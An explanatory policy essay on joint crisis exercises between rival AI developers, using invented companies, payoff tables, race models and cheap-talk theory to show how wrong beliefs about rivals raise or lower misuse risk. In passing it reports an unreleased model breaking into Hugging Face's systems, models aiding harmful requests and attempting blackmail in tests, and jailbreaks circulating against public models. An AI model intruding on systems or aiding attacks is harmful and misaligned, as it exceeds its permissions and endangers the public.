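# Joint Scenario Exercises Between Rival AI Developers and Misperception of Misuse Risk

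## What is a joint scenario exercise, and what can rival developers misjudge?

A joint scenario exercise is a rehearsal in which people from two or more rival organisations respond to the same invented crisis. Among AI companies the idea is fairly new and mostly concerns misuse risk, the risk that people deliberately use an AI model to cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or a biological attack. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete with one another, and each has to guess how much a rival's model would help an attacker, how well the rival guards it, and what the rival would do in an emergency. A misperception is a wrong guess about any of these. Supporters of joint exercises hope that rehearsing together makes these guesses more accurate. Nobody has yet shown this for AI developers.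 There seems to be no public record of a cross-developer misuse exercise whose organisers measured participants' beliefs before and after. The case for holding one rests on theory, analogy with hostile states and partial evidence.

Suppose the police separately warn two frontier developers, A and B, that a criminal group has boasted of using a leading AI model to prepare an attack. The police don't know which company's model it is, or whether the plan involves malware or a pathogen. A's staff search their logs and find four accounts whose owners have been splitting worrying requests into small, harmless-looking pieces. These might be the whole plot, part of it, or a few curious students. A doesn't know whether B got the same warning, what B has found, or what B is about to do, and B doesn't know these things about A. If A closes the four accounts, the group may move to B's model, where nobody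 will know why the new customers have arrived. If A waits, B may go public first.

### An exercise from start to finish

A and B could rehearse that week using the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a standard procedure among US emergency planners. Its worked examples are about chemical spills, but the stages carry over fairly well.

Planners set the objective before anyone writes the scenario. It has to be specific and measurable, so "build trust" would not work because an observer could not check it. In the sample objective, city staff must receive, write and send a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing about a spill. For A and B, a usable objective might be that each company decides, within two hours of simulated time, whether to tell the other about suspicious accounts and exactly what to say.

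The next step is to write the scenario, which should be plausible and hard enough to make the players work, with enough technical detail that they don't spend the morning arguing about the facts. If A's staff write it alone, B's fictional model will behave the way A already imagines it does, and A will only see its own guess played out. Planners of larger exercises keep a "ground truth" document listing details that must stay fixed throughout. It would make sense for both companies or a neutral third party to agree on that list.

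Players make the decisions, a facilitator reveals events and keeps the discussion on the objective, and evaluators and note takers record what happens. In larger exercises, a "simulation cell" plays whoever isn't in the room, which for A and B might mean the police, a hospital and a journalist. The choice of players matters because if A sends its communications team and B sends the people who can switch a model off, B learns very little about what A would do.

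During play, the facilitator introduces new pieces of information called injects. Planners usually script these in order and hold a few in reserve in case the discussion stalls. For example, on the simulated Tuesday a journalist might call both companies about a rumour, and on Wednesday somebody might open an account with B using a payment card that A has already blocked. The facilitator can give the second inject to B's team alone, so the two teams know different things, as they would in a real incident.

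The players respond by deciding what to do and explaining why. HSEEP facilitators remind them that the exercise is a no-fault environment, because otherwise some people won't decide. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* reports that some players refuse to make any decision for fear that others will judge it wrong. That fear would presumably be worse in front of a competitor.

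Players hold a debrief, or "hot wash", straight after the exercise. In its *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020), the US cyber agency CISA has them discuss whether they met the objectives, what went well and what gaps remain. The evaluators meet separately and draft an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. Participants debate the draft at a further meeting, and each agreed correction gets an owner and a deadline. Someone then has to track the corrections until they are finished.

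This procedure doesn't suit the purpose A and B have for it. Evaluators under HSEEP test procedures by comparing what players did with what their plans required. A tabletop exercise may also aim at "changes in perceptions", but these are perceptions of plans and policies, and the typical participants are fire, police and health services, who are broadly on the same side. None of the standard debrief questions would lead A's staff to say what they believed about B on Monday morning and what they believe now. Anyone running an exercise to correct misperceptions would have to add a question about this.

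### Tabletop exercises and their neighbours

A and B have just been through a tabletop exercise, in which participants say what they would do as a facilitator reveals events. These events, called injects, arrive more or less on schedule whatever the players choose. In a wargame, opposing players make decisions that change the situation the others face. If A closes the four accounts there, a team playing the criminals decides where to go next, so A's decision changes what B has to deal with.

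The line between the two isn't sharp. In its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the UK Ministry of Defence traces modern wargaming to two Prussian officers in the 1820s and accepts that there is no single agreed definition. Its working definition describes a loop in which players' decisions shape events and those events shape their next decisions. The wargaming author Peter Perla's 1990 definition, reproduced by the Naval Postgraduate School, has players represent opposing sides. That doesn't fit A and B well, because their opponents in the story are the criminals, while A and B are competitors with a shared problem. NATO Allied Command Transformation offers a looser test that suits them better. It requires that people make decisions, something creates friction, and the players have to live with the consequences. Even without an enemy, friction can come from incomplete information or from negotiation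 between players with different private goals.

The same handbook separates wargames from exercises that check whether people follow the plan. Its warning that wargames don't predict events, and that no two runs come out alike, applies to both. If B's team shuts its model down in the game, A learns that B's people can imagine doing so and how they argue for it. That is useful, but it doesn't predict what B would do.

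In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies racing towards very powerful AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) call their game a tabletop exercise in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, but it behaves more like a wargame because teams steal one another's secrets and disrupt one another's plans. It is also not a joint scenario exercise, because it is designed for participants to play the rivals, whereas in a joint exercise each developer's staff play their own company.

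In a joint evaluation, by contrast, developers test each other's models and nobody rehearses a decision. The leading example is from the summer of 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its in-house tests on OpenAI's public models, with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off. These included tests of whether the models would support human misuse. OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on Anthropic's models, and both companies published their results on 27 August. The word "exercise" in the title can cause confusion, because a test like this can show one developer how another's model answers a dangerous request but not who at the other company would take an urgent call on a Sunday.

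Routine information sharing is the most ordinary of the practices related to joint scenario exercises. Several frontier developers exchange safety and security information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025, which *FMF Information Sharing* describes as covering vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), threats, and capabilities of concern. In the FMF's *Progress Update*, members report having shared all three. The FMF defines threats as attempts to break into or manipulate the models themselves, so a criminal who pays for an ordinary account and asks careful questions doesn't obviously fall under any heading, though the jailbreak he uses would. In a presentation, the FMF also distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, which runs one way from company to authority after the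 event, and from incident response, which happens in real time among everyone affected. Companies may also brief governments voluntarily, and the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes such briefings as possibly informal and ongoing. These practices pass on facts about the world, but each company still has to guess what the others would do with them.

### What A can get wrong about B

No one appears to have published a measurement of one developer's mistaken beliefs about another, so all the examples here are invented except one, which is partly real.

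A can misjudge, in either direction, how much B's model helps an attacker. A's testers might ask B's public model biology questions, get refusals and conclude that criminals must be using something else, unaware that a jailbreak circulating for a month makes the model very helpful. Or A might read B's published statement that it can't rule out dangerous capabilities as an admission that the model has them, when B's staff wrote it as a precaution. Published documents don't settle the matter. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) pointed out that outsiders struggle to verify system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. The cards often described a model before its final safety training, while outsiders could use only the version after it. They added that adversaries may have reasons to "exaggerate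 or under-report" what their models can do. They were thinking of states, but a company could also have reasons to look powerful to investors and harmless to regulators.

A can misjudge B's safeguards as easily as its model's abilities. A might query B's model through a bare programming interface, get an alarming answer and decide that B is reckless, when B in fact has staff who review such conversations and close the accounts within the hour. Or A might make the opposite mistake, reading B's long and serious safety policy and assuming that somebody is on duty at the weekend. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan Terror Attacks and Attempted Blackmail*, Anthropic's researchers found two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, more permissive than expected towards clearly harmful requests. This is only partial evidence that Anthropic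 had overestimated a rival's safeguards, because nobody seems to have written down the expectation beforehand, and the test, run with outside safeguards switched off, measured only part of the protection against misuse.

A can be right about B's model and safeguards and still be wrong about what B intends to do. A might expect B to say nothing and keep selling, and so rush out a public statement that tips off the group when B was a day away from giving the police a name. Or A might assume that B will suspend the suspicious accounts, relax, and find out on Friday that B never planned to. Public promises are weak evidence of what a developer intends. In 43 runs of the game Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues often saw teams playing tech firms stress safety to governments while giving it low priority in their own decisions. They also report that deception was common even under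 agreements to slow down. These were players acting as companies, as recalled by the people who ran the games, so the pattern suggests what to look for but can't establish how any real developer behaves.

The last of the four, what B believes about A, is the hardest to judge. By Wednesday A has found nothing conclusive and stays quiet, assuming that B regards it as a careful company and will take the silence to mean there is nothing to report. B takes it for a cover-up and goes to the regulator. The opposite mistake is at least as plausible. A is sure that B sees it as a rival that would turn any admission into a sales pitch, so A never calls. B had thought nothing of the kind and spends the week waiting for a call.

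So A can be too alarmed about B or not alarmed enough, and too much alarm is not necessarily the safer error. Which error does more damage depends on whether A responds to a rival it thinks dangerous by tightening its own safeguards or by loosening them to keep up. Different kinds of error also need different remedies. Testing B's model can help A judge how much the model helps an attacker and, partly, how well B guards it. Learning about B's intentions, and what B believes about A, requires watching B's staff make decisions.

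### Confidence-building measures

A joint scenario exercise is a kind of confidence-building measure, the diplomatic term for a voluntary step meant to make rivals more predictable to each other. States developed these measures during the Cold War, setting up hotlines for nuclear crises and inviting each other to observe manoeuvres that might otherwise look like preparations for an attack.

In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to ask which measures might suit AI. Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face writing in a personal capacity. The proceedings list hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, labels that mark AI-generated content, joint attempts to break models,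 shared test data and tabletop exercises. Most of the discussion concerns states, but the observation that safety research is to some degree separate from performance research also matters for companies. It means competitors can cooperate on safety without handing over what they compete on. The workshop's evidence was that commercial labs already gave away some of their safety work.

In two short paragraphs on tabletop exercises, they wrote that exercises improve readiness and joint planning and make misunderstandings less likely in a real conflict. They added that states can learn each other's emergency procedures, and that exercises "between competitors" can improve "the mutual understanding of intentions" and bring up scenarios nobody had considered. They suggested holding these exercises in Track II settings, meaning unofficial contact between rivals through academics, retired officials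 or other private individuals.

Shoker and colleagues proposed this without running an exercise to test it or surveying players, and they cited no study to support the claim about intentions. That claim also covers only one of the four things A can misjudge. To assess the model itself, they thought system cards needed backing from joint attempts to break the model, which is closer to a joint evaluation than to a rehearsal.

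The word "confidence" also poses a difficulty, because the proceedings present these measures as ways of reducing hostility and improving trust, and trust can be misplaced. If B's safeguards are poor, an exercise that leaves A feeling better about B has made A's misperception worse. In that case, a successful exercise might well leave A's staff more worried than before.

Shoker and colleagues acknowledged practical obstacles. They noted that in February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined to take the US defence secretary's call on a hotline meant for such moments. They also warned that low trust can make even simulation exercises difficult to organise. This is a problem for A and B, because the companies with the most to learn about each other may be the least willing to take part in one.

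## When does a wrong belief about a rival raise misuse risk?

A developer's belief about a rival affects misuse risk only if changing that belief would change what the developer does. Safety frameworks, the published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, are a good place to look for decisions that depend on such beliefs. Several companies have rules that make their own caution depend partly on what rivals do. These rules differ enough that the same mistake about a rival could have opposite effects at two companies.

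### How rivals enter the safety frameworks

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival has released a comparable model without them. The plainest example is in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025. It lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in some area if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a highly dangerous model in that area without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back up that claim.

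To use this clause honestly, OpenAI needs a good estimate of a rival's safeguards, both to establish that they are weaker than its own and to keep its own stronger. If it underestimates them, it could relax its rules and end up with weaker safeguards than the rival without realizing it. The clause guards against this by requiring rigorous confirmation. A less prominent OpenAI provision sets a lower standard of evidence. When the company's internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, using "any public evidence" of how those models are safeguarded. That evidence is mostly system cards and policies, which are hard to check.

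OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No replacement seems to be public yet.

Anthropic rewrote its own rules on 24 February 2026. It had previously committed to bringing the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives a belief about rivals as a reason for the change, saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

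The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could also afford, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

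"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so a model doesn't qualify just because it could help someone make a known biological weapon. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its present protections against that danger regardless of what its rivals do. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least that strong and recommends that the whole industry go further, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations alone. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk from other companies' models, it must publish what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must both approve.

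The promises to delay may already matter. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its research-automation threshold, judging by the models it expects to build rather than those it has. Which promise applies then depends on what its competitors are about to build, which is hard to find out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw Anthropic's unredacted risk report and a good deal of internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, although Anthropic's own report had put the speed-up at less than the required factor of two. A rival reading only the redacted version would have much less evidence.

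A lack of information about rivals therefore affects the two companies differently. If OpenAI can't confirm that a rival is careless, its marginal-risk clause doesn't apply and its safeguards stay in place. If Anthropic can't establish that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful, neither of its promises to delay applies. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell, but says it would strongly consider pausing even where the appendix doesn't require it. Learning that its rivals are careful could make Anthropic more careful, but OpenAI could become less careful if it learned that a rival is careless.

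Companies also have to choose what to compare a model with when they decide whether it is dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve frameworks as they stood that December, gives the wording. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework counts the harm a model would add to a world without generative AI, so a rival's release can't move the baseline. OpenAI similarly compares biological and chemical help with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model would not do so if a rival's model already made the scenario possible, so a wrong belief about the rival could lead Meta to conclude mistakenly that its own model was below its critical threshold. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework did take rivals into account, however, warning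 that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

A developer has some reason to consider a rival's behaviour when choosing its own safeguards. Suppose companies A and B have models that are equally useful to an attacker, who can try both, and each company's safeguards stop 90% of attackers. If the two sets of safeguards work independently, the attacker gets through somewhere 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Without A's safeguards, the attacker would always succeed, so they cut the chance of success by 81 percentage points. If B has no safeguards, A's make no difference, because the attacker can always use B's model.

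On these numbers, wrongly believing that B has no safeguards is much worse than wrongly believing that it has some. If A drops its safeguards because of the first mistake, the attacker's chance of success rises from 19% to 100%. If A keeps them because of the second, it loses time and money but adds no risk. When A's model is more useful to an attacker than B's, A's safeguards matter even if B has none, because they block help that B's model couldn't provide. A could therefore also raise the risk by dropping its safeguards because it overestimates B's capability, even if it is right that B has no safeguards.

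### A decision to delay

Suppose A and B each choose between releasing a new model this month and delaying it to add a safeguard against misuse, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for A, counting its profit, its reputation and its concern about harm to the public.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | 10 | 2 |
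| **A releases** | 8 | 4 |

A does best when both companies delay, because both models are then better guarded and neither company loses customers to the other. It does worst when it delays alone. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B delaying. A then expects 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p* from delaying and 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p* from releasing, so delaying is better for A when it thinks B is more likely than not to delay (*p* > 1/2).

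Suppose the true probability is 0.8 but A believes it is 0.3. A expects 4.4 from delaying and 5.2 from releasing, so it releases. With the correct estimate, it would expect 8.4 from delaying and 7.2 from releasing, so it would delay. Correcting the belief gets the safeguard built and makes A better off, but only if the correction moves A's estimate from below 0.5 to above it. If the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.4, or from 0.6 to 0.9, A understands B better but makes the same decision.

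The result changes if A's payoff from releasing while B delays is 12 instead of 8, perhaps because B's customers are so valuable that A would gain more from having the market to itself. Delaying is still worth 2 + 8*p*, but releasing is now worth 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 8*p*. Releasing is worth 2 more for every value of *p*, so A releases whatever it believes about B. Even if joint exercises let each company predict the other perfectly, both would still release. Preventing this would require changing the payoffs, for example through a law, customers who insist on the safeguard, or an agreement to delay together, which antitrust law might restrict.

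Finally, suppose the 8 is restored, and the true probability that B delays is 0.3 but A believes it is 0.8. A delays because it wrongly expects B to delay too. If the exercise corrects this belief, A releases without the safeguard because it now expects 5.2 from doing so instead of 4.4 from delaying. The public loses a protection that existed only because A was wrong, so the exercise raises misuse risk by making A's belief more accurate.

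The example treats B's probability of delaying as fixed, but it may depend on what B expects A to do. If B has the same payoffs and also puts A's chance of delaying at 0.3, B will release too. A's pessimism will then be correct, although both companies would have preferred to delay together. Telling only A that B is careful wouldn't help, since B is about to release. Both beliefs have to change, and each company has to know that the other's has changed. This seems to be the best theoretical reason for a joint rehearsal rather than separate briefings, though it doesn't show that a rehearsal can shift beliefs this way.

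Something like the case where correction makes A less careful may have happened in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Many people had understood the earlier policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't keep similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the stronger impression. If a rival had been relying on that impression, the revision corrected an overestimate. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, thanked Anthropic for being open about the change but argued that breaking the promises had still made trust and coordination between companies harder. In the example's terms, *p* went down. There is no public evidence that any rival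 changed a release decision because of the revision.

### What the race models add

So far A has been wrong about whether B will be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman instead studied what teams know about their rivals' capability. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

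In the AI race modeled by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus the "enmity" between teams if another team does. At an enmity of 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe win. The researchers found that more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. They also found that more information about rivals' capabilities, or a team's own, can increase the danger.

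Suppose there are two teams, the enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each wins half the time when both choose the same safety level. Raising safety by a small amount then adds half that amount to a team's expected payoff, because the team wins half the races. It also subtracts the safety level times that amount, because the team now loses some races it would have won. The two effects balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, and the average chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

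If everybody knows everything, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because with any more, the team behind could win by taking fewer precautions. The average chance of disaster is two thirds, the same as when each team knows only its own capability, so at these settings the whole increase comes from teams learning about themselves. If the maximum capability is 2 instead, the chance is 0 when teams know nothing, one third when each knows only its own capability, and five twelfths when everybody knows everything, so learning about the rival adds some danger.

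Individual races can differ from the averages. Suppose again that the maximum is 1 and A's capability is 0.9. If A knows only this, it chooses a safety level of 0.45. If A then learns that B is at 0.8, it cuts its safety level to 0.1 because B is right behind. If it instead learns that B is at 0.1, it raises its safety level to 0.8 because B is far behind. True information about B can therefore raise or lower A's safety level, depending on whether the race is close.

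Emery-Xu, Park and Trager developed this line of work in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They kept the trade-off between safety and performance and a disaster that hurts everyone, and again compared races in which capabilities are unknown, privately known and publicly known. They varied how decisive a small lead is, rather than assuming that the best performer always wins, and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also separated two effects of revealing capabilities. Rivals who discover that they are far apart may stop cutting corners, while those who discover that they are close may cut more. Which effect is larger depends on the conditions of the race, so these models don't support a general rule for or against companies revealing their capabilities to one another.

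Some findings from the race models also apply to misuse. Building and testing safeguards takes time, so a company that learns its rival is a week behind has a reason to skip them, whether the danger is a criminal with a chatbot or an AI that escapes control. This reasoning applies best to beliefs about capability and release dates. The findings about distant rivals apply poorly. In the race models, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a large lead makes everyone safer. But a criminal can also use the laggard's model if it is good enough for the attack. If B is two years behind A but its model can already help with a pathogen, A's lead doesn't protect the public from misuse by B's customers.

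The models are less useful for beliefs about safeguards. Teams in them choose safety levels without seeing each other's, and one team never finds out that another has been lax. The teams also hold no wrong beliefs. A team may not know its rival's capability, but it knows the correct odds and correctly predicts how a rival of any given capability would behave. The models therefore compare ignorance with knowledge, whereas a joint exercise is supposed to replace a wrong belief with a right one. The 81-point calculation and the table above are better guides here, and they point towards correcting A when it thinks B is more careless than B really is.

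### When accurate information does harm

True beliefs could also make A less cautious, such as learning that the race is close or that its rival is careless. Learning how a rival works can do harm even if nobody's opinion of anybody changes. When METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic was speeding up its own research, Anthropic redacted a lot of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons favor redaction, so an outsider can't tell how much the safety reason mattered. Sharing details about safeguards can also be risky. If B tells A exactly which requests get past its filters, that is useful to A but also an information hazard, meaning true information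 that could help someone cause harm if it spread.

Knowing that B is careless can still make A safer, because A has more options than the two in the table. A company that discovers a hole in a rival's safeguards can also tell the rival, warn the authorities, or watch for criminals who are using both models. In the crisis that A and B rehearsed, if A wrongly trusts B to suspend the accounts, A does nothing and the group carries on. So overestimating B may be harmless, or even helpful, when A is deciding whether to delay a release, but dangerous when A is deciding whether to contact B or the authorities.

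Rules that force a company to act when it finds a danger can also discourage it from finding one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out this argument for Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the old rules, crossing a capability threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, which might mislead its rivals and the public. If that is right, a weaker promise might produce more honest reports. However, the argument comes from a company explaining why it relaxed its own commitments, and it would be hard to check from outside.

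Learning about a rival can also make a company more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, and he gives no figures. This mechanism differs from the one in the table, where A is careful because it expects B to be. In Amodei's account, A becomes careful because it learns that B's caution is helping B win something that A also wants.

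OpenAI and Anthropic both recently described delaying advanced models for safety reasons. The delays look like joint action, but either company might have done the same without a rival. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Finding out whether a belief about the other company influenced either decision would require asking the people who made it.

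## How could an exercise correct a wrong belief?

B's staff know the most about how B makes decisions, but A's staff rarely get to question them. A joint scenario exercise gives A's staff a day to watch B's staff make decisions and ask about their reasons. If the two companies rehearse the week in which the police warn them about a criminal group, A's beliefs about B could become more accurate in several ways, some more reliable than others.

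The most mundane way an exercise could correct a wrong belief is by teaching developer A about developer B's procedures. A might find out that B's engineer on duty can close an account at any hour, but switching off a whole model needs approval from a vice-president who is often asleep in another time zone. A would then stop reading six hours of silence from B as a cover-up. B could explain its procedures in an email, but an exercise might reveal details the email left out, such as that nobody answers the listed phone number on Sundays.

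A also sees how B's people make decisions under pressure. B's published policy may say that it balances customers' privacy against public safety, but A learns almost nothing from that. On the simulated Wednesday, with a journalist on the phone, B's team has to strike that balance, and A hears which argument wins and who defers to whom. B's reasons can be more useful to A than the decision itself. If B's team holds back a release mainly because its lawyer fears a lawsuit, A should expect less caution from B when a lawsuit is unlikely.

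An exercise could also reveal that the companies use the same words for different things. Suppose both promise to "suspend" suspicious accounts. At A, a suspended customer can't return, and staff keep the logs for the police. At B, suspension disables one access key, and the customer can get another with the same payment card. The companies could read each other's policies for years without noticing the difference, because each would assume the other's promise meant the same as its own. In an exercise, the difference would come out when the facilitator announces that the criminals are using B's model again.

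Finally, A can learn what B believes about A. For example, B's team might say in the debrief that it never called A because it expected A to leak the story.

### Why A can't simply ask

How far A should believe B's people depends on what B gains by misleading A. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it, and so may make it whether or not it is true. The political scientist James Fearon made this problem central to his account of war in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). He started from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there should usually be a bargain that both would prefer. Writers often explained the failure to find one by saying a government had misjudged its enemy's strength or will to fight. Fearon thought this incomplete, because governments can talk. He wanted to know why German leaders in 1914 didn't ask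 the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

He answered that governments have reasons to misrepresent themselves. They may exaggerate their strength or resolve to win concessions, or hide them to avoid revealing a weakness or looking like the aggressor. In his model, one state can seize as much disputed territory as it likes, and the other can first announce what it would fight for. If a fierce announcement led the first state to seize less, every government would make one, including those that would never fight. The announcement therefore carries no information, and the first state takes the same amount whatever it hears, unless it chooses at random.

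The release decision in the previous section has the same problem. If B has the same payoffs as A, it gets 10 or 8 when A delays and 4 or 2 when A releases. B is better off if A delays, whatever B plans to do, so it has a reason to say "we'll delay too" even if it won't.

Cheap talk can convey some information even when the two sides want somewhat different things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. It shows that the sender will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies, and that the messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

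Suppose, as an invented example, that a score from 0 to 100 measures the strength of B's safeguards. B knows the score, and A starts out thinking every score equally likely. A wants its estimate to be right, B wants it to be 10 points too high, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between A's estimate and the one it wants. B can't credibly report an exact score, because if A believed it, B would add 10. But B can credibly say "weak" if the score is below 30 and "strong" if it is above, and A then estimates 15 or 65, the middle of each range. At exactly 30, B would like A to think 40, which is 25 points from both estimates, so B has no reason to prefer either word. Below 30 B does better with "weak", and above 30 with "strong". Three words would not work. If B wanted A's estimate to be only 2 points too high, as many as five words could work, and at 25 points or more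 A could learn nothing from B's words.

A should therefore be able to rely on what B says for some purposes. Both companies want the right person to answer the phone, so B has little reason to lie about its weekend phone number. Their interests differ more on how good B's safeguards are, where A should expect a vague and flattering answer, and most on whether B will delay a release. The example also shows a second source of the confusion over "suspend", because "strong" covers everything from 30 up. A needs to know B's cutoff, and could find out by asking B's team to apply the word to a specific invented model.

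Participants in laboratory experiments tell each other more than these theories predict. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) investigated why, using teams, and found that most truthful messages were also the best strategy given what the senders believed about their opponents. This is mildly encouraging for exercises, but it suggests that frankness depends on what each team expects of the other. If B's people expect A to discount everything they say, they have less reason to be frank.

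Fearon listed three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win a war. Emotion may bias their judgement, the question may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different answers, or one side may know something the other doesn't. Only disagreement of the third kind is rational in his strict sense, but the first two may be just as common between A and B. A's staff may think B reckless because they dislike its chief executive, or because nobody at A has worked through what B could do with the logs it is known to keep. An exercise could help with either problem without B disclosing anything confidential.

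Fearon's second explanation for war is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a bargain. An exercise doesn't solve this problem, because even if B's team is honest about what the company would do, B's board may later decide otherwise.

### How far the evidence should move A

Suppose A thinks there is a 0.3 probability that B will delay its next release. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume B is either careful and will delay, or careless and won't. In the exercise, B's team faces an invented version of the decision and delays. A careful company's team would do this with probability 0.9. A careless company's team might well delay too, since a competitor is watching and no money is at stake, so assume it would do so with probability 0.6.

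The chance that B is careful and its team delays is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The chance that B is careless and its team delays is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. After seeing a delay, A should put the probability that B is careful at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39. This is higher than the initial 0.3 but still below the 0.5 at which A's own decision would change.

Suppose instead that B opens its records and shows that it held back a past model to finish a safeguard. A careful company would have done this with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.2. The same calculation puts the probability that B is careful at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, so A delays. A careful company is equally likely to pass either test, but the records are better evidence because a careless company would usually fail the second.

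How B produces the evidence matters as much as its type. The table adds three variations, all with invented probabilities and starting from 0.3.

| What A sees | Chance if B is careful | Chance if B is careless | A's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's team delays in the game | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| B's team releases in the game | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A team that B chose for its caution delays in the game | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
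| Records show a delay at a past release that A chose | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Records show one delay that B chose from five past releases | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

The last row is the least obvious. A careless company that delays 20% of its releases has a 67% chance of having delayed at least one of five releases (1 − 0.8⁵, if the decisions are independent). If B can pick the best example from its files, A learns no more from the records than from the game, so A or a neutral party should choose which release to look at. *Essays in strategic information transmission*, a thesis, gives some experimental support for this. In its games, players could partly verify messages, and average payoffs were higher when the receiver controlled the checking than when the sender did, although behaviour was also more erratic.

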